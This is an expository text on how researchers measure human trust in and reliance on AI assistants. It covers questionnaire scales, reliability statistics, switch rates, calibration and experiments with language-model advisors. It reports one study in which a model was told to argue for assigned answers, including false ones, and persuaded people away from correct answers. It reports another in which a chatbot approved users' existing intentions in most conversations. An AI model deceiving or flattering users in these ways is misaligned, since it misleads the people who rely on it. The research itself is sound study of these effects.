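When an editor rates the statement "I can trust the system", she may be thinking of the assistant, the server or the company that supplies both. An experiment by Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) shows how much this can matter. In it, 162 people checked facts that an AI tool had supposedly extracted from science articles. About 30 per cent of the facts were wrong. To help them check, each person had either the full article, three relevant passages from it, or a language model's explanation. Everyone then answered the S-TIAS twice, once about the AI tool and once about the supporting information.

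Trust in the supporting information was almost the same in all three groups, between 5.5 and 5.7 out of 7. Trust in the AI tool was 5.4 among people who had read the explanations, compared with 4.1 for those with the full article and 4.3 for those with the passages. A researcher who had asked only about the supporting information would have concluded that the explanations made no difference to trust. Trust in the AI tool also correlated with how often people accepted its answers (0.57, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no linear relation), while trust in the supporting information barely did (0.06).

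More specific wording would help, but a reworded scale needs fresh testing because people judge a technology differently depending on what it is called. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications alter the items of the scales they use, for instance by replacing "the system" with "the artificial intelligence". Researchers rarely retest the altered scales. In *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration*, Heron and Lau (2026) kept 12 items from the Trust Perception Scale and nine from a scale for industrial robots, and reworded them to fit a conversation with a small social robot. They checked that people answered the new items consistently, but with 29 participants they could not test much else. A researcher who wants to keep the original items can instead use the instructions to tell people that "the system" means the assistant and that the question concerns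 its handling of backups.

### When to ask

A questionnaire given before people encounter a system can measure the attitudes they bring to it. McGrath and colleagues measured people's general tendency to trust other people and to trust machines, then had them read about a particular AI system. Trust in people was only weakly related to trust in the AI. Trust in machines was related to it more consistently, especially when the AI was described as having done its job well. Asking the editors beforehand whether "most people can be trusted" would therefore be a poor way to explain differences among them.

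Most studies measure trust once, at the end. Heron and Lau's participants spent about 25 minutes solving puzzles with the robot and then filled in both questionnaires. Those whose robot offered encouragement and help unprompted reported more trust than those whose robot mostly waited for questions. A single measurement at the end can't show when that difference arose, or whether trust fell and then recovered each time the robot misheard someone.

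The timing caused a further problem in five of the 29 sessions, where speech recognition failed in more than 60 per cent of exchanges. Heron and Lau left these sessions out of their main analysis because the robot could not hold a conversation, so the ratings could hardly describe trust in a working robot. Including them roughly halved the estimated effect of the more responsive robot. But excluding them may have exaggerated the effect, since the robot's style could have influenced whether the conversation broke down.

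The main reason to have a three-item scale is that people can answer it repeatedly, which lets researchers track trust as it changes. But answering repeatedly may also change the trust being measured. For example, an editor who has to rate her wariness of the assistant after every request may start checking backups she would otherwise have ignored.

### Scoring the answers

On the Jian scale, a 7 for "dependable" indicates trust, while a 7 for "deceptive" indicates distrust. Researchers therefore reverse the five negative items by subtracting each answer from 8, so that a 7 becomes a 1, and then average all 12 items. Suppose Alice, the film's editor, and Bob, the technician, both rate the assistant. The arrows in the table show the reversal.

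| Statement about the assistant, shortened | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| It is deceptive | 2 → 6 | 1 → 7 |
| It behaves in an underhanded way | 1 → 7 | 1 → 7 |
| I am suspicious of it | 5 → 3 | 1 → 7 |
| I am wary of it | 6 → 2 | 1 → 7 |
| Its actions will do harm | 4 → 4 | 1 → 7 |
| I am confident in it | 5 | 3 |
| It provides security | 4 | 3 |
| It has integrity | 4 | 4 |
| It is dependable | 6 | 3 |
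| It is reliable | 6 | 3 |
| I can trust it | 5 | 3 |
| I am familiar with it | 5 | 3 |
| **Mean of all 12 after reversal** | **4.75** | **4.75** |

Alice's reversed items add up to 22 and her positive items to 35, so her score is 57 divided by 12, or 4.75. Bob's reversed items add up to 35 and his positive items to 22, so he gets the same score.

The alternative is to leave the negative items as they are and calculate two means. Alice then scores 5.0 for trust and 3.6 for distrust, while Bob scores 3.1 and 1.0. Alice depends on the assistant but watches it closely, while Bob sees nothing sinister in it but has little reason to depend on it. A demonstration that the assistant works might persuade Bob to trust it, but the company would need to find out what Alice suspects. The S-TIAS would also give them different scores, 5.3 for Alice and 3.0 for Bob, but it wouldn't show that Alice is suspicious.

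### What Cronbach's alpha measures

The figure that researchers most often report about a scale's quality is Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently people answer its items. If those who rate the assistant as more dependable than others do also rate it as more reliable and say they are more confident in it, alpha is high. When the items vary by similar amounts, it is approximately

α = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

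where *k* is the number of items and *r* is the average correlation between pairs of them, after reversing the negative ones. With 12 items and an average correlation of 0.55, alpha is 6.6 / 7.05, or 0.94, which is the value that McGrath and colleagues found for the Jian scale. Many researchers treat 0.7 as the lowest acceptable value.

A low alpha is a reason for caution. In *Explaining AI Without Code*, Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026) gave 20 people four subscales of a Trust in Automation questionnaire (familiarity, predictability, propensity to trust and confidence) and found an alpha of 0.60, which they describe as questionable. Someone can be familiar with a system without being inclined to trust it, so a single alpha across these subscales may be low even if everyone answers carefully. With only 20 people, the estimate of alpha is also imprecise.

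A high alpha is easier to misread, because it doesn't show that the items measure only one thing. A 12-item scale could have six items about trust and six about how modern the system looks. If items within each half correlate at 0.7 and items from different halves correlate at zero, the average correlation is about 0.32, and alpha is still 0.85.

A high alpha also doesn't show that the items measure trust. Three items asking whether people enjoy using the assistant would probably produce a high alpha too. The S-TIAS reached an alpha of 0.97 in McGrath and colleagues' tests, which with three items implies an average correlation between items of about 0.92. People answered the three statements almost as if they were the same question, so their answers were consistent, but the second and third items added little to what the first one covers.

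### Whether the scores reflect trust

Alpha measures a scale's reliability, or consistency, but showing that the scale is valid, meaning that it measures what it claims to, takes other evidence. One way to get it is to show people better and worse systems and see whether the scores differ. McGrath and colleagues had people read about a virtual assistant that helps customers choose a phone plan. In one version, the assistant had previously recommended a plan with poor reception and too little data, and in another it had given good advice. The average S-TIAS score was 2.7 for the bad assistant and 5.2 for the good one. A separate experiment varied the assistant's integrity. An assistant that put companies that had paid for placement at the top of the list without telling the customer scored 2.9, against 5.3 for an honest one.

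So dishonesty lowers scores on the short scale, even though none of its items is about integrity, but a low score does not identify the fault. In the experiment, the dishonest assistant's customer also ended up paying more than necessary, so some people may have marked the assistant down for giving bad advice rather than for being dishonest.

Scharowski and colleagues used videos instead of stories. They showed each of 1,485 people in the United States a chatbot and a self-driving car, one performing well and the other badly. The bad chatbot stated that the sky was brown, and the bad car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian at a crossing. The systems that performed well received much higher trust scores on the Jian scale.

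Satisfaction with a product would show the same pattern, so a valid trust scale must also be distinguishable from measures of related concepts. Scharowski and colleagues asked about emotions and found that trust correlated at 0.41 with positive feelings such as enthusiasm, so the scale measures more than a good mood. To rule out that it measures general approval of the system, researchers would need to compare it with a measure of approval in a similar way.

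Another test of a trust questionnaire is how well its scores predict what people intend to do. In McGrath and colleagues' first two studies, models that included people's trust scores explained at least 70 per cent of the variation in how strongly they intended to use the AI. That figure is less impressive because people rated "I can trust the system" and "I would follow the system's recommendation" within minutes of each other on similar seven-point scales. McGrath and colleagues also note that people do not always act on their intentions.

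A more basic difficulty is that Mayer and colleagues and Lee and See both define trust as requiring the trustor to be vulnerable, and participants in these experiments had nothing to lose. They read about someone's phone contract or watched a car they were not sitting in. When Scharowski and colleagues asked how risky each scenario was, participants rated the reliable chatbot only 8 out of 100 on average. Answers about such a chatbot may be better evidence of perceived trustworthiness than of trust. The film company has an advantage here because its staff would be rating an assistant that can delete their work.

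### Whether distrust is the opposite of trust

Alice and Bob need separate trust and distrust scores only if distrust is more than a lack of trust. Lewicki and colleagues describe two camps that disagree about whether it is. Jian and colleagues found strong negative correlations between the trust and distrust items and concluded that trust and distrust were opposite ends of one dimension.

Later researchers tested this with factor analysis, which looks for a small number of underlying quantities, or factors, that could explain why answers to some items rise and fall together. In 2008 Spain and colleagues compared one-factor and two-factor models of the Jian scale and found evidence for two separate but related factors. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023) concludes from their result that reversing the negative items and adding them to the positive ones mixes up two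 different things. It also cites studies of online banking and shopping in which trust and distrust coexisted.

Scharowski and colleagues made the same comparison for AI. Two factors described the answers better than one, but the fit was still imperfect. The comparative fit index, which measures how well a model fits the data, has a maximum of 1 and a conventional threshold of 0.95. It was 0.887 for the one-factor model and 0.952 for the two-factor model. On another measure, where lower is better and a value below 0.06 indicates a good fit, the values were 0.157 and 0.103, respectively.

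The correlation between the trust and distrust scores was −0.70. Random error in people's answers weakens any correlation, and the standard correction for this brings it to about −0.77. If the two scores measured the same thing in opposite directions, the corrected figure should be close to −1.

However, the wording may have created the second factor. On the Jian scale, the five distrust items come first and are all worded negatively, while the trust items are all worded positively. Some people agree too readily with whatever they read, and others are reluctant to call anything deceptive. Either habit would make the negative items correlate with one another even if trust and distrust were a single attitude. McGrath and colleagues, who also found two factors, say they cannot rule this out.

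Evidence from emotions has the same weakness. In Scharowski and colleagues' data, positive feelings were related more strongly to trust (0.41) than to distrust (−0.17), and negative feelings more strongly to distrust (0.46) than to trust (−0.32). This fits Luhmann's view that distrust is more emotionally charged than trust, but the same pattern would appear if people tended to answer pleasant items alike and unpleasant items alike. A better test would include positively worded statements about the absence of distrust, such as "The assistant has nothing to hide". If answers to these grouped with the distrust items, wording could not explain the second factor.

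Until someone settles whether there is one dimension or two, it makes sense to report two scores, because readers can't recover them from a single average. Those who believe in one dimension can still combine the scores themselves.

### Instrumental and relational trust in generative AI

The older scales treat the machine as a tool, but people now also talk to AI systems about their worries. *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore distinguishes instrumental trust, a judgement of how reliable and competent the system is, from relational trust, which grows out of emotional vulnerability and responsiveness, as it does between people. The researchers collected 63 items from existing scales for machines, robots and people, and added nine from interviews and focus groups. In an online survey, 1,546 people in China and the United States rated all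 72 items. Factor analysis and the removal of weak or repetitive items left 22, which a new sample of 1,426 people then answered.

The items form four factors:

- Competence trust has six items, including "The AI is reliable", and is the instrumental part.
- Affective trust also has six, including "AI is my close friend", and is the clearest relational part.
- Benevolence and integrity has five, mostly from a questionnaire about trust between people. One asks whether the person could confide in the AI without it telling others.
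- Perceived risk has five, four of which are distrust items from the Jian scale.

The four-factor model fitted the new sample well. Competence trust and affective trust correlated at 0.59, so people with more of one tended to have more of the other, but the two are far from identical. Perceived risk was related much more strongly to competence trust than to affective trust (absolute correlations of 0.60 and 0.27). People who thought AI deceptive or harmful thus tended to think less of its abilities, but this view was a much weaker predictor of whether they felt close to it.

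Some of the affective items measure trust only in a loose sense. Agreeing with "I like using AI for chatting to relax" expresses enjoyment, and "I feel that the AI is a part of me" sounds more like attachment. Neither involves depending on the AI for anything that could go wrong. The item about confiding fits the definition of Mayer and colleagues much better, because the AI could fail to keep a secret. The study shows that closeness to AI is different from confidence in its competence, but whether closeness is a kind of trust depends on the definition.

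Sun and colleagues also sorted the second sample into groups of people with similar answers, and settled on six:

| Profile | Share | Pattern of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Full-spectrum low-risk trusters | 53.7% | High on all kinds of trust, low on risk |
| Moderate trusters | 24.7% | Middling on everything |
| Uncertain distrusters | 7.4% | Middling on competence, low on affective trust and on benevolence and integrity |
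| Rational trusters | 6.0% | High on competence and on benevolence and integrity, low on affective trust and risk |
| Full-spectrum distrusters | 4.6% | Low on all kinds of trust, high on risk |
| Full-spectrum high-risk trusters | 3.7% | High on all kinds of trust and on risk |

The rational trusters are good evidence that people can rate an AI as competent without feeling close to it. Sun and colleagues take the high-risk trusters as evidence that trust and distrust can coexist, for example in someone who values a chatbot's emotional support but suspects its commercial motives. They may be right, but people who agree with almost every statement would get similar scores, and the group is small enough, at 3.7 per cent, that such people could make up much of it. Attention checks don't rule this out, because they only catch people who don't read the items.

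### Comparing results between studies

Many studies use none of these scales in their original form. De Souza and colleagues reviewed 34 articles on human-robot trust, seven of which were themselves reviews. Of the 27 that measured trust, seven relied mainly on validated scales, meaning scales that researchers had tested in the ways described above. Nine used their own questions, eight combined several kinds of measure, sometimes including validated scales, and three relied on self-reports such as interviews.

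Two of the custom questions show why this makes results hard to compare. "Overall, how much would you trust an automated system?" is about trust in automation in general, while "How trustworthy did the robot appear to you?" is about the perceived trustworthiness of one robot. If people gave a higher rating in the second study, it could be because the robot was good, because they rated a particular machine more kindly than machines in general, or because people more readily say that a machine appears trustworthy than that they would trust it.

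Even established scales do not share a common unit. Heron and Lau converted the answers on their scale for industrial robots to a range of 0 to 100 so that they could compare them with the percentages from the Trust Perception Scale. The people who had worked with the less responsive robot rated it on both scales after the same session, and gave it an average of 39 on the scale for industrial robots and 59 on the Trust Perception Scale. If two separate studies had reported these figures, a reader could easily have concluded that one robot was more trusted than the other. Comparisons within a study are safer, and here the responsive robot scored higher on both scales.

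### Single questions in population surveys

Surveys of whole populations often have room for only one question about trust in AI. If the sample is representative and the wording stays the same from year to year, the answers can show whether the share of people who say they trust AI is rising, or whether it is higher among young people. Random misreadings of the question largely cancel out over thousands of answers.

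A single question has no alpha, because there are no other items to compare it with, and researchers cannot tell from the answers what people had in mind. A survey that Sun and colleagues ran from November 2024 to April 2025 illustrates the problem. If they had asked their second sample only "Do you trust AI, yes or no?", the low-risk, high-risk and rational trusters, who made up 63 per cent, would probably have said yes. The moderate trusters and uncertain distrusters could have answered either way, depending on how they understood the question, so the share saying yes could have been anywhere from 63 to 95 per cent. That figure would also have combined people who consider AI a close friend with people who merely find it useful and some who trust it but think it dangerous.

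Comparisons between countries are even riskier. Chinese participants were more likely than Americans to be low-risk trusters, but Sun and colleagues found that people in the two countries with the same underlying level of trust answered some items differently. The researchers could detect and adjust for this because their questionnaire had 22 items. With only one item, they could not have distinguished a difference in how people use the answer scale from a difference in trust. The study's percentages do not describe either country as a whole, because participants came from online panels and the second survey was limited to people who had used generative AI.

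## Measuring reliance and whether it fits the system's reliability

Questionnaire scores measure only how much the film company's staff say they trust the AI assistant. To find out whether staff follow its advice, and how often they would be right to, a researcher has to record what they do with the advice and compare that with how often the advice is correct.

### Answering before and after the advice

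In many experiments, a person answers a question alone, sees the system's advice, and then answers again. Psychologists call this procedure the judge-advisor system, and the person who decides is the judge. They have mostly used it with human advisors.

Suppose the company tests its staff on 100 folders from the server. For each folder, they read a list of files and decide whether a complete backup exists. The assistant then gives its own yes-or-no answer, and they decide again. Afterwards someone checks the backup drive to see which answers were right.

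The first answer, given before a person sees the AI's, shows what they would have said without help. Irons and colleagues did not ask for one in their study of AI-extracted facts. People saw the AI tool's answer immediately and marked it as correct or incorrect, so the study measured how often they accepted it. Some of them might have found the same answer in the article by themselves.

However, asking people for a first answer can distort the result, because they may be reluctant to back down from it. In everyday use, people often consult an assistant before forming a view, and may then rely on it more than a judge-advisor experiment suggests. Records of real conversations avoid this problem but have a bigger one. As *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out, they show what users type next, but users' private beliefs and later decisions remain largely unobserved.

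People can also change their answers when they see a question a second time, even without advice. Researchers can measure this with a control group that answers twice without advice.

### Agreement rate, switch rate and weight of advice

The agreement rate is the share of final answers that match the advice. It overstates reliance when people would have given the same answer without the advice. If an editor's initial answers matched the assistant's on 60 of the 100 folders, and she ignored its advice on the other 40, her agreement rate would be 60 per cent even though the advice changed none of her answers.

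The switch rate avoids this because it includes only cases where the advice conflicts with the person's first answer. It is the share of those cases in which the person adopts the advice. But it leaves out any effect of advice that confirms the first answer, such as making an editor confident enough to delete the originals without another check. It also depends on how sure people were at first, since someone who was guessing may change her answer for no particular reason.

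Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, allow for this by comparing the switch rate with a chance baseline of

(1 − *c*) / 2

where *c* is the person's confidence in the first answer, from 0 to 1. By this formula, a person who is certain never switches by chance, and a person with no confidence does so half the time. In their first experiment, the switch rates that mattered came from questions on which people had little confidence, and the baseline averaged 40 per cent. A switch rate of 61 per cent is less striking against that baseline than it would be if people had been sure of their answers. The formula assumes that a confidence of zero means a pure guess, but on a question with two options, some people may call a guess 50 per cent.

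The same researchers also measure shifts in confidence that are too small to change a person's answer. They place confidence on a scale from −100 (certain of the opposite answer) to +100 (certain of the advisor's answer), and the score is half the change. An editor whose confidence in her own answer drops from 60 to 20 per cent moves from −60 to −20, so she scores 20 points even though she did not switch answers.

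When answers are numbers, researchers can calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Suppose Bob, the technician, estimates that the recordings will need 400 gigabytes of storage. The assistant's estimate is 600, and Bob changes his to 500. His weight of advice is (500 − 400) / (600 − 400), or 0.5. It would be 0 if he had ignored the assistant and 1 if he had adopted its figure.

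The formula is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, and it exaggerates small movements when the two are close. If the assistant had said 410 and Bob had moved from 400 to 430, perhaps because he remembered another folder, his weight of advice would be 3. Averages can also hide differences between people. A mean of 0.5 could come from a group in which everyone moved halfway to the assistant's figure, or from one in which half adopted the figure and half ignored it.

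Nor does the number show whether Bob gave the advice the right weight. If his errors and the assistant's are independent, and neither tends to guess too high or too low, the weight that minimises the average squared error is

*w* = *b*² / (*b*² + *a*²)

where *b* is the typical size (the standard deviation) of Bob's errors and *a* is that of the assistant's. If Bob is typically wrong by 60 gigabytes and the assistant by 30, *w* is 3,600 / 4,500, or 0.8, so a weight of 0.5 is too low. If Bob is the more accurate one and the figures are reversed, *w* is 0.2, and the same 0.5 is too high.

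None of these measures suits long written advice. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) instead measured how similar people's written plans were to the output of a generative AI. Of the plans people submitted after seeing the AI's advice, 25 per cent were more than 80 per cent similar to it, compared with 1 per cent among people who had received no advice. The comparison is necessary because two plans for the same task will overlap somewhat anyway. People who relied more on the advice gained more confidence in both the AI and themselves.

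### Calibration, resolution and specificity

To judge whether people rely on a system to the right extent, researchers need to know how good the system is. Lee and See describe the fit between trust and a system's capabilities in terms of calibration, resolution and specificity.

Calibration concerns how closely the level of trust matches the system's capability. On a graph with capability along the bottom and trust up the side, well-calibrated trust lies on the diagonal. Points above it are overtrust, and points below it are what Lee and See call distrust.

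Resolution is how precisely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Suppose the company tries three assistants, which are right 50, 70 and 90 per cent of the time. An editor who expects each to be right 70 per cent of the time has the correct average but no resolution, so she can't choose between them. Another editor expects 30, 50 and 70 per cent, which is 20 points too low for each, but her resolution is perfect and she would pick the best one. The company could help the second editor by telling her that she is too pessimistic, but the first needs to learn how the assistants differ.

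Specificity is the extent to which trust applies to a particular part of the system or a particular moment. An editor's trust has high functional specificity if she trusts the assistant to copy files, which it does well, but not to decide which files are duplicates, which it does badly. Her trust has high temporal specificity if it drops when the assistant loses its connection to the backup drive and recovers when the connection returns.

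Measuring calibration directly requires trust and capability to be on the same scale, and they rarely are. A score of 5.3 out of 7 on a trust questionnaire does not correspond to any particular rate of correct answers. Newen, Bodemer and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI*, call verifying a full match "practically unattainable". They instead tested whether 196 people trusted an image classifier with 90 per cent validation accuracy more than one with 80 per cent. Participants rated both on qualities such as reliability and trustworthiness. In Lee and See's terms, this tests resolution, and people could pass while still trusting both classifiers far too much.

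In *CRiDiT*, Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) describe a chatbot testbed that estimates the user's trust and the chatbot's trustworthiness, each on a scale from 0 to 1. It subtracts the second from the first and reports over-trust or under-trust if the gap exceeds a threshold. But the trustworthiness estimate depends on an observer's rating of how serious each strength or fault is, which the researchers acknowledge is a judgement, not a measurement of answer quality. A gap of 0.2 therefore doesn't mean that a user expects 20 percentage points more correct answers than the chatbot gives. After 144 recorded steps, the researchers concluded that future versions should compare the evidence itself, because two summary numbers lose too much of it.

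Temporal specificity requires measurements during the task. People can give a continuous rating by moving a slider as they use the system, but the slider distracts them from the task, and they may forget to move it. Physiological measures, such as heart rate, sweating and eye movements, don't require answers, but they are hard to interpret. Ding and colleagues note that heart rate reflects stress and not necessarily trust. An editor's pulse may rise because she doubts the assistant or because she has a deadline. Eye movements are more informative, because someone who keeps looking back at the file list is probably checking the advice, though she may be checking because the company requires it. These signals are more useful when combined with ratings and choices, including in models that predict trust over time.

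### Misuse and disuse

Poor calibration matters mainly because it affects how people use automation. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley defined misuse as overreliance on automation and disuse as its neglect or underuse. Misuse can lead people to monitor automation badly or make biased decisions. They also described abuse, in which designers and managers automate a task without enough regard for its effects on the people who work with the system. Abuse can lead to both misuse and disuse.

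Parasuraman and Riley observed that false alarms are a common cause of disuse, and that they often occur because designers ignore how rare the fault is. Suppose 10 of the company's 1,000 backups are faulty. The assistant raises an alarm for all 10 and for 5 per cent of the 990 good ones, so the staff receive about 60 alarms, of which about 50 are false. They may well start to ignore the alarms, even though the assistant detected every fault.

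*A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001) reports that research has often found both underuse and overreliance. An average over many people can hide both. If half the staff accept every suggestion and half reject every one, the average switch rate is 50 per cent, which looks moderate.

According to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007), people may also continue to depend on diagnostic automation after its reliability falls below about 75 per cent, even when they would do better to ignore it. That figure isn't a general limit, because whether people should ignore the automation depends on how well they do without it.

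### Relying heavily without discriminating

The folder test shows why the amount of reliance is not enough to judge whether someone relies well. Suppose Alice, who edits the film, and Bob each disagree with the assistant about 40 of the 100 folders. The assistant is right about 28 of the 40 in both cases. Each folder has only two possible answers, so Alice's and Bob's first answers are right for the other 12.

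| In the 40 cases of conflict | Alice | Bob | Always switching | Never switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switches when the advice is right (28 cases) | 21 | 21 | 28 | 0 |
| Switches when the advice is wrong (12 cases) | 9 | 3 | 12 | 0 |
| Final answers that are right | 24 | 30 | 28 | 12 |

Alice switches 75 per cent of the time both when the advice is right (21 of 28 cases) and when it is wrong (9 of 12). She would have done equally well, on average, by ignoring the folders and switching at random three times out of four. She gets 24 answers right, 21 by switching and 3 by keeping her own answer, which is 4 fewer than if she had always followed the assistant.

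Bob makes just as many good switches but only 3 bad ones, so he finishes with 21 + 9 = 30 right answers. That is more than he got without help and more than the assistant got alone. This is unlikely to be luck, because someone who switched on 24 of the 40 folders at random would make 3 or fewer bad switches only about once in 200 attempts.

Alice's switch rate is 75 per cent and Bob's is 60 per cent. If they both agreed with the assistant about the other 60 folders from the start and kept those answers, their agreement rates are 90 and 84 per cent. These measures show that Alice relies on the assistant somewhat more, which fits the higher trust score she gave it on the three-item questionnaire, but they don't show that her reliance is much less useful.

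Some published measures separate the two kinds of case. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) uses two rates. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to correct advice when their own first answer was wrong. Relative self-reliance is how often they keep a correct first answer when the advice is wrong. Alice scores 75 per cent on the first and 25 per cent on the second, and Bob scores 75 per cent on both. A low first rate points to disuse, and a low second rate points to misuse.

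Psychologists use signal detection theory to study how people tell a signal from noise. Here, it provides a way to calculate one number for discrimination and another for the general tendency to switch from the same figures. The first, *d*′, is *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), where *H* is the rate of switching to right advice, *F* is the rate of switching to wrong advice, and *z* converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve. Alice's *d*′ is 0 because her two rates are the same. Bob's is 0.67 − (−0.67), or about 1.35.

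Neither approach shows how well Alice and Bob could have done with the information they had. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compares people with a rational decision-maker who has the same information. It separately measures how much people lose by following advice too often or too rarely and how much they lose by following it in the wrong cases.

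Suppose first that the file lists contain enough evidence to identify every mistake the assistant makes. A rational decision-maker would switch 28 times and get all 40 folders right. Alice switched 30 times, which allows at most 38 right answers. She lost 2 by switching too often and the other 14 by choosing the wrong cases. Bob switched 24 times, which allows at most 36 right answers. He lost 4 by switching too rarely and 6 by choosing the wrong cases. Alice's switching rate was closer to the ideal than Bob's, and nearly all of her losses came from poor discrimination.

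Now suppose the lists contain no evidence about which advice is wrong. A rational decision-maker would always switch, since the assistant is right in 28 of the 40 disagreements. Alice gets 24 right, 4 fewer than if she had always switched, and the whole difference comes from switching too rarely. The same choices that looked like slight over-reliance now count as under-reliance, even though she followed 75 per cent of the wrong advice. Researchers who call people over-reliant because they accepted wrong answers should therefore check whether those people had any way to tell that the answers were wrong.

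### Experiments with advice from language models

Jones, Wong and colleagues tested whether people adjust how much they rely on a language model based on its record. Psychology undergraduates answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and facts, then discussed five of them with an advisor and answered each of those again. In the first experiment, which had 123 participants, the advisor was GPT-4.5. The researchers told it to argue for an assigned answer and allowed it to make false claims. It argued for the correct answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations, depending on the participant's group. Participants learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the fifth conversation, the model always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers measured how often people switched answers.

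A second experiment, with 128 participants, was identical except that nobody learned the correct answers. The third randomly assigned 420 people to learn the correct answers or not, and also to have a conversation or see only a one-line hint. The table shows how often people who had conversations switched on the fifth question.

| Experiment | Advisor always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
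|---|---|---|---|
| First, with feedback | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Second, without feedback | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Third, with feedback | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| Third, without feedback | 38% | not tested | 48% |

When people got feedback, they relied much more on an advisor with a good record, though in the first experiment an advisor that had been wrong four times in a row still persuaded 61 per cent of them. Without feedback, the advisor's record made no significant difference in either experiment, so people's reliance had almost no resolution, in Lee and See's terms.

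Switch rates are lower in the third experiment mainly because it used different questions. In the first two experiments, people's confidence on the final question averaged about 20 per cent. The third used the question they had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95 per cent on average, and the model always argued for the wrong answer. Every switch was therefore an error, so the experiment isolates over-reliance. But it can't detect disuse, because a person who rejected all advice would get a perfect score.

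A switch does not have to reflect trust in the advisor, either. In the third experiment, conversations persuaded 42 per cent of people, while a hint that only stated an answer persuaded 17 per cent. People in both groups could learn from the advisor's record if they had feedback, so much of the difference probably came from the model's arguments. The model was also instructed to be as persuasive as possible, so an ordinary assistant might have less influence. In a fourth experiment, language models persuaded people 83 per cent of the time, while human advisors persuaded them 65 per cent of the time, which suggests that how easily people are persuaded depends on the advisor.

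In the second experiment, people's ratings of the advisor did not match how often they followed its advice. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated how often it had been wrong at 3.0 if it had always been right before the last question and 4.0 if it had always been wrong. On the last question, they followed its advice almost equally often in both cases. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may have had some sense that the advisor was unreliable, but not enough to change their behaviour.

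There are two reasons not to make too much of this. First, people also rated how likely they would be to follow the advisor in a real situation, which is closer to trust, and those ratings did not differ by a statistically significant amount (4.5 against 3.9). Second, the ratings covered all five conversations, while the switch rate covered only the last, on a question people knew little about. In the earlier conversations, on questions they felt sure of, people who disagreed with the advisor switched 83 per cent of the time if it was always right and 53 per cent if it was always wrong. This gap was already present in the first conversation, so people were probably reacting to the quality of each claim and not to the advisor's record. They may have remembered these exchanges when they gave their ratings.

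In the fact-checking experiment by Irons and colleagues, people who read a language model's explanations trusted the AI tool more, and relied on it more, than people who had the full article. Their reported trust was 0.97 standard deviations higher, and the number of its answers they accepted was 1.34 standard deviations higher. Researchers conventionally call a difference of 0.8 on this measure, Cohen's *d*, large.

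About 70 per cent of the tool's answers were right, so the researchers treated an acceptance rate of 70 per cent as appropriate. The people with the full article came very close, accepting 71.5 per cent. But a person could also meet this standard by accepting 70 per cent of the answers at random. We can estimate how well each group told right answers from wrong ones from the reported acceptance and accuracy rates, if we assume that exactly 30 per cent of the answers they saw were wrong.

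| Supporting information | Answers accepted | Right answers accepted (estimate) | Wrong answers accepted (estimate) | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 71.5% | 91% | 26% | 85.7% |
| Three passages | 64.7% | 84% | 19% | 83.1% |
| Explanation by a language model | 86.5% | 98% | 60% | 80.8% |

The shares of correct judgements in the last column do not differ significantly, so a study that measured only accuracy would have found little. But the explanations more than doubled the acceptance of wrong answers, while people with the passages rejected more right answers. Which group did best depends on how much harm each kind of error does. In the backup case, wrongly believing that a copy exists can destroy the recordings, while wrongly doubting it delays someone by a few minutes.

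The study may understate over-reliance, because the researchers excluded articles where people had opened too little of the supporting information. This removed careless participants, but also anyone who trusted the tool so much that they saw no need to check. The study also does not show that trust caused the reliance. People rated their trust after the task, and Irons and colleagues suggest that those who had accepted many answers may have inferred that the tool was accurate.

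*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports a clearer case of attitude and behaviour diverging. The study had 572 participants, some of whom served as advisors. The others had a chance to win £97 in a lottery and decided in advance how much of it they would give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. The lottery was real, and the researchers promised to divide the winner's money as the winner had chosen.

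People rated the language model as much more trustworthy than the human advisors (*d* = 0.92) and its advice as more convincing (*d* = 0.91). Yet they donated similar amounts, averaging £25.80 after talking to the model, £28.30 after talking to a person, and £30.40 without advice. None of these differences was statistically significant. About a third of those with a human advisor did not believe they had talked to a human, but excluding them did not change the donation results.

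Maier and colleagues point out that the advisors' recommendations could explain why people who said they trusted the model seemed to ignore it. When the advisors named an amount, the model suggested £36.70 on average and the humans £35.90, so anyone who followed such advice exactly would have given about the same with either advisor. The model also approved of what the person already intended to do in 87 per cent of conversations, compared with 47 per cent for human advisors. Someone who receives only approval can follow the advice completely without changing anything, and if an advisor recommends exactly the amount the person first chose, the weight of advice cannot be calculated. An experiment could test whether people act on their greater trust in the model by having both kinds of advisor recommend the same amount, well away from each person's first choice, and comparing how much people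 change their choices.

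## Formal models of trust and agents that learn to trust

Questionnaires and records of reliance measure trust that people already have. A programmer who wants to build a machine that decides how far to trust someone needs a rule that turns evidence about the trustee into an action. Debnath and colleagues call such rules computational models and contrast them with socio-cognitive models such as Castelfranchi and Falcone's. In their view, computational models suit structured, predictable settings but capture context and intention poorly.

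### Marsh's formula

In 1994 the computer scientist Stephen Marsh proposed a model with three kinds of trust. Basic trust is an agent's overall readiness to trust, which depends on all its past experience. General trust is its trust in one other agent, whatever the task. Situational trust is its trust in that agent on a particular occasion; Marsh, for example, would trust his brother to drive him to the airport but not to fly the plane.

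Each kind of trust is a number from −1, which means complete distrust, up to but not including +1. Marsh excluded +1 because it would mean blind trust, and someone who trusts blindly has not considered the other party. Zero can describe a stranger or someone with a mixed record.

The formula for situational trust is

situational trust = *U* × *I* × *T*

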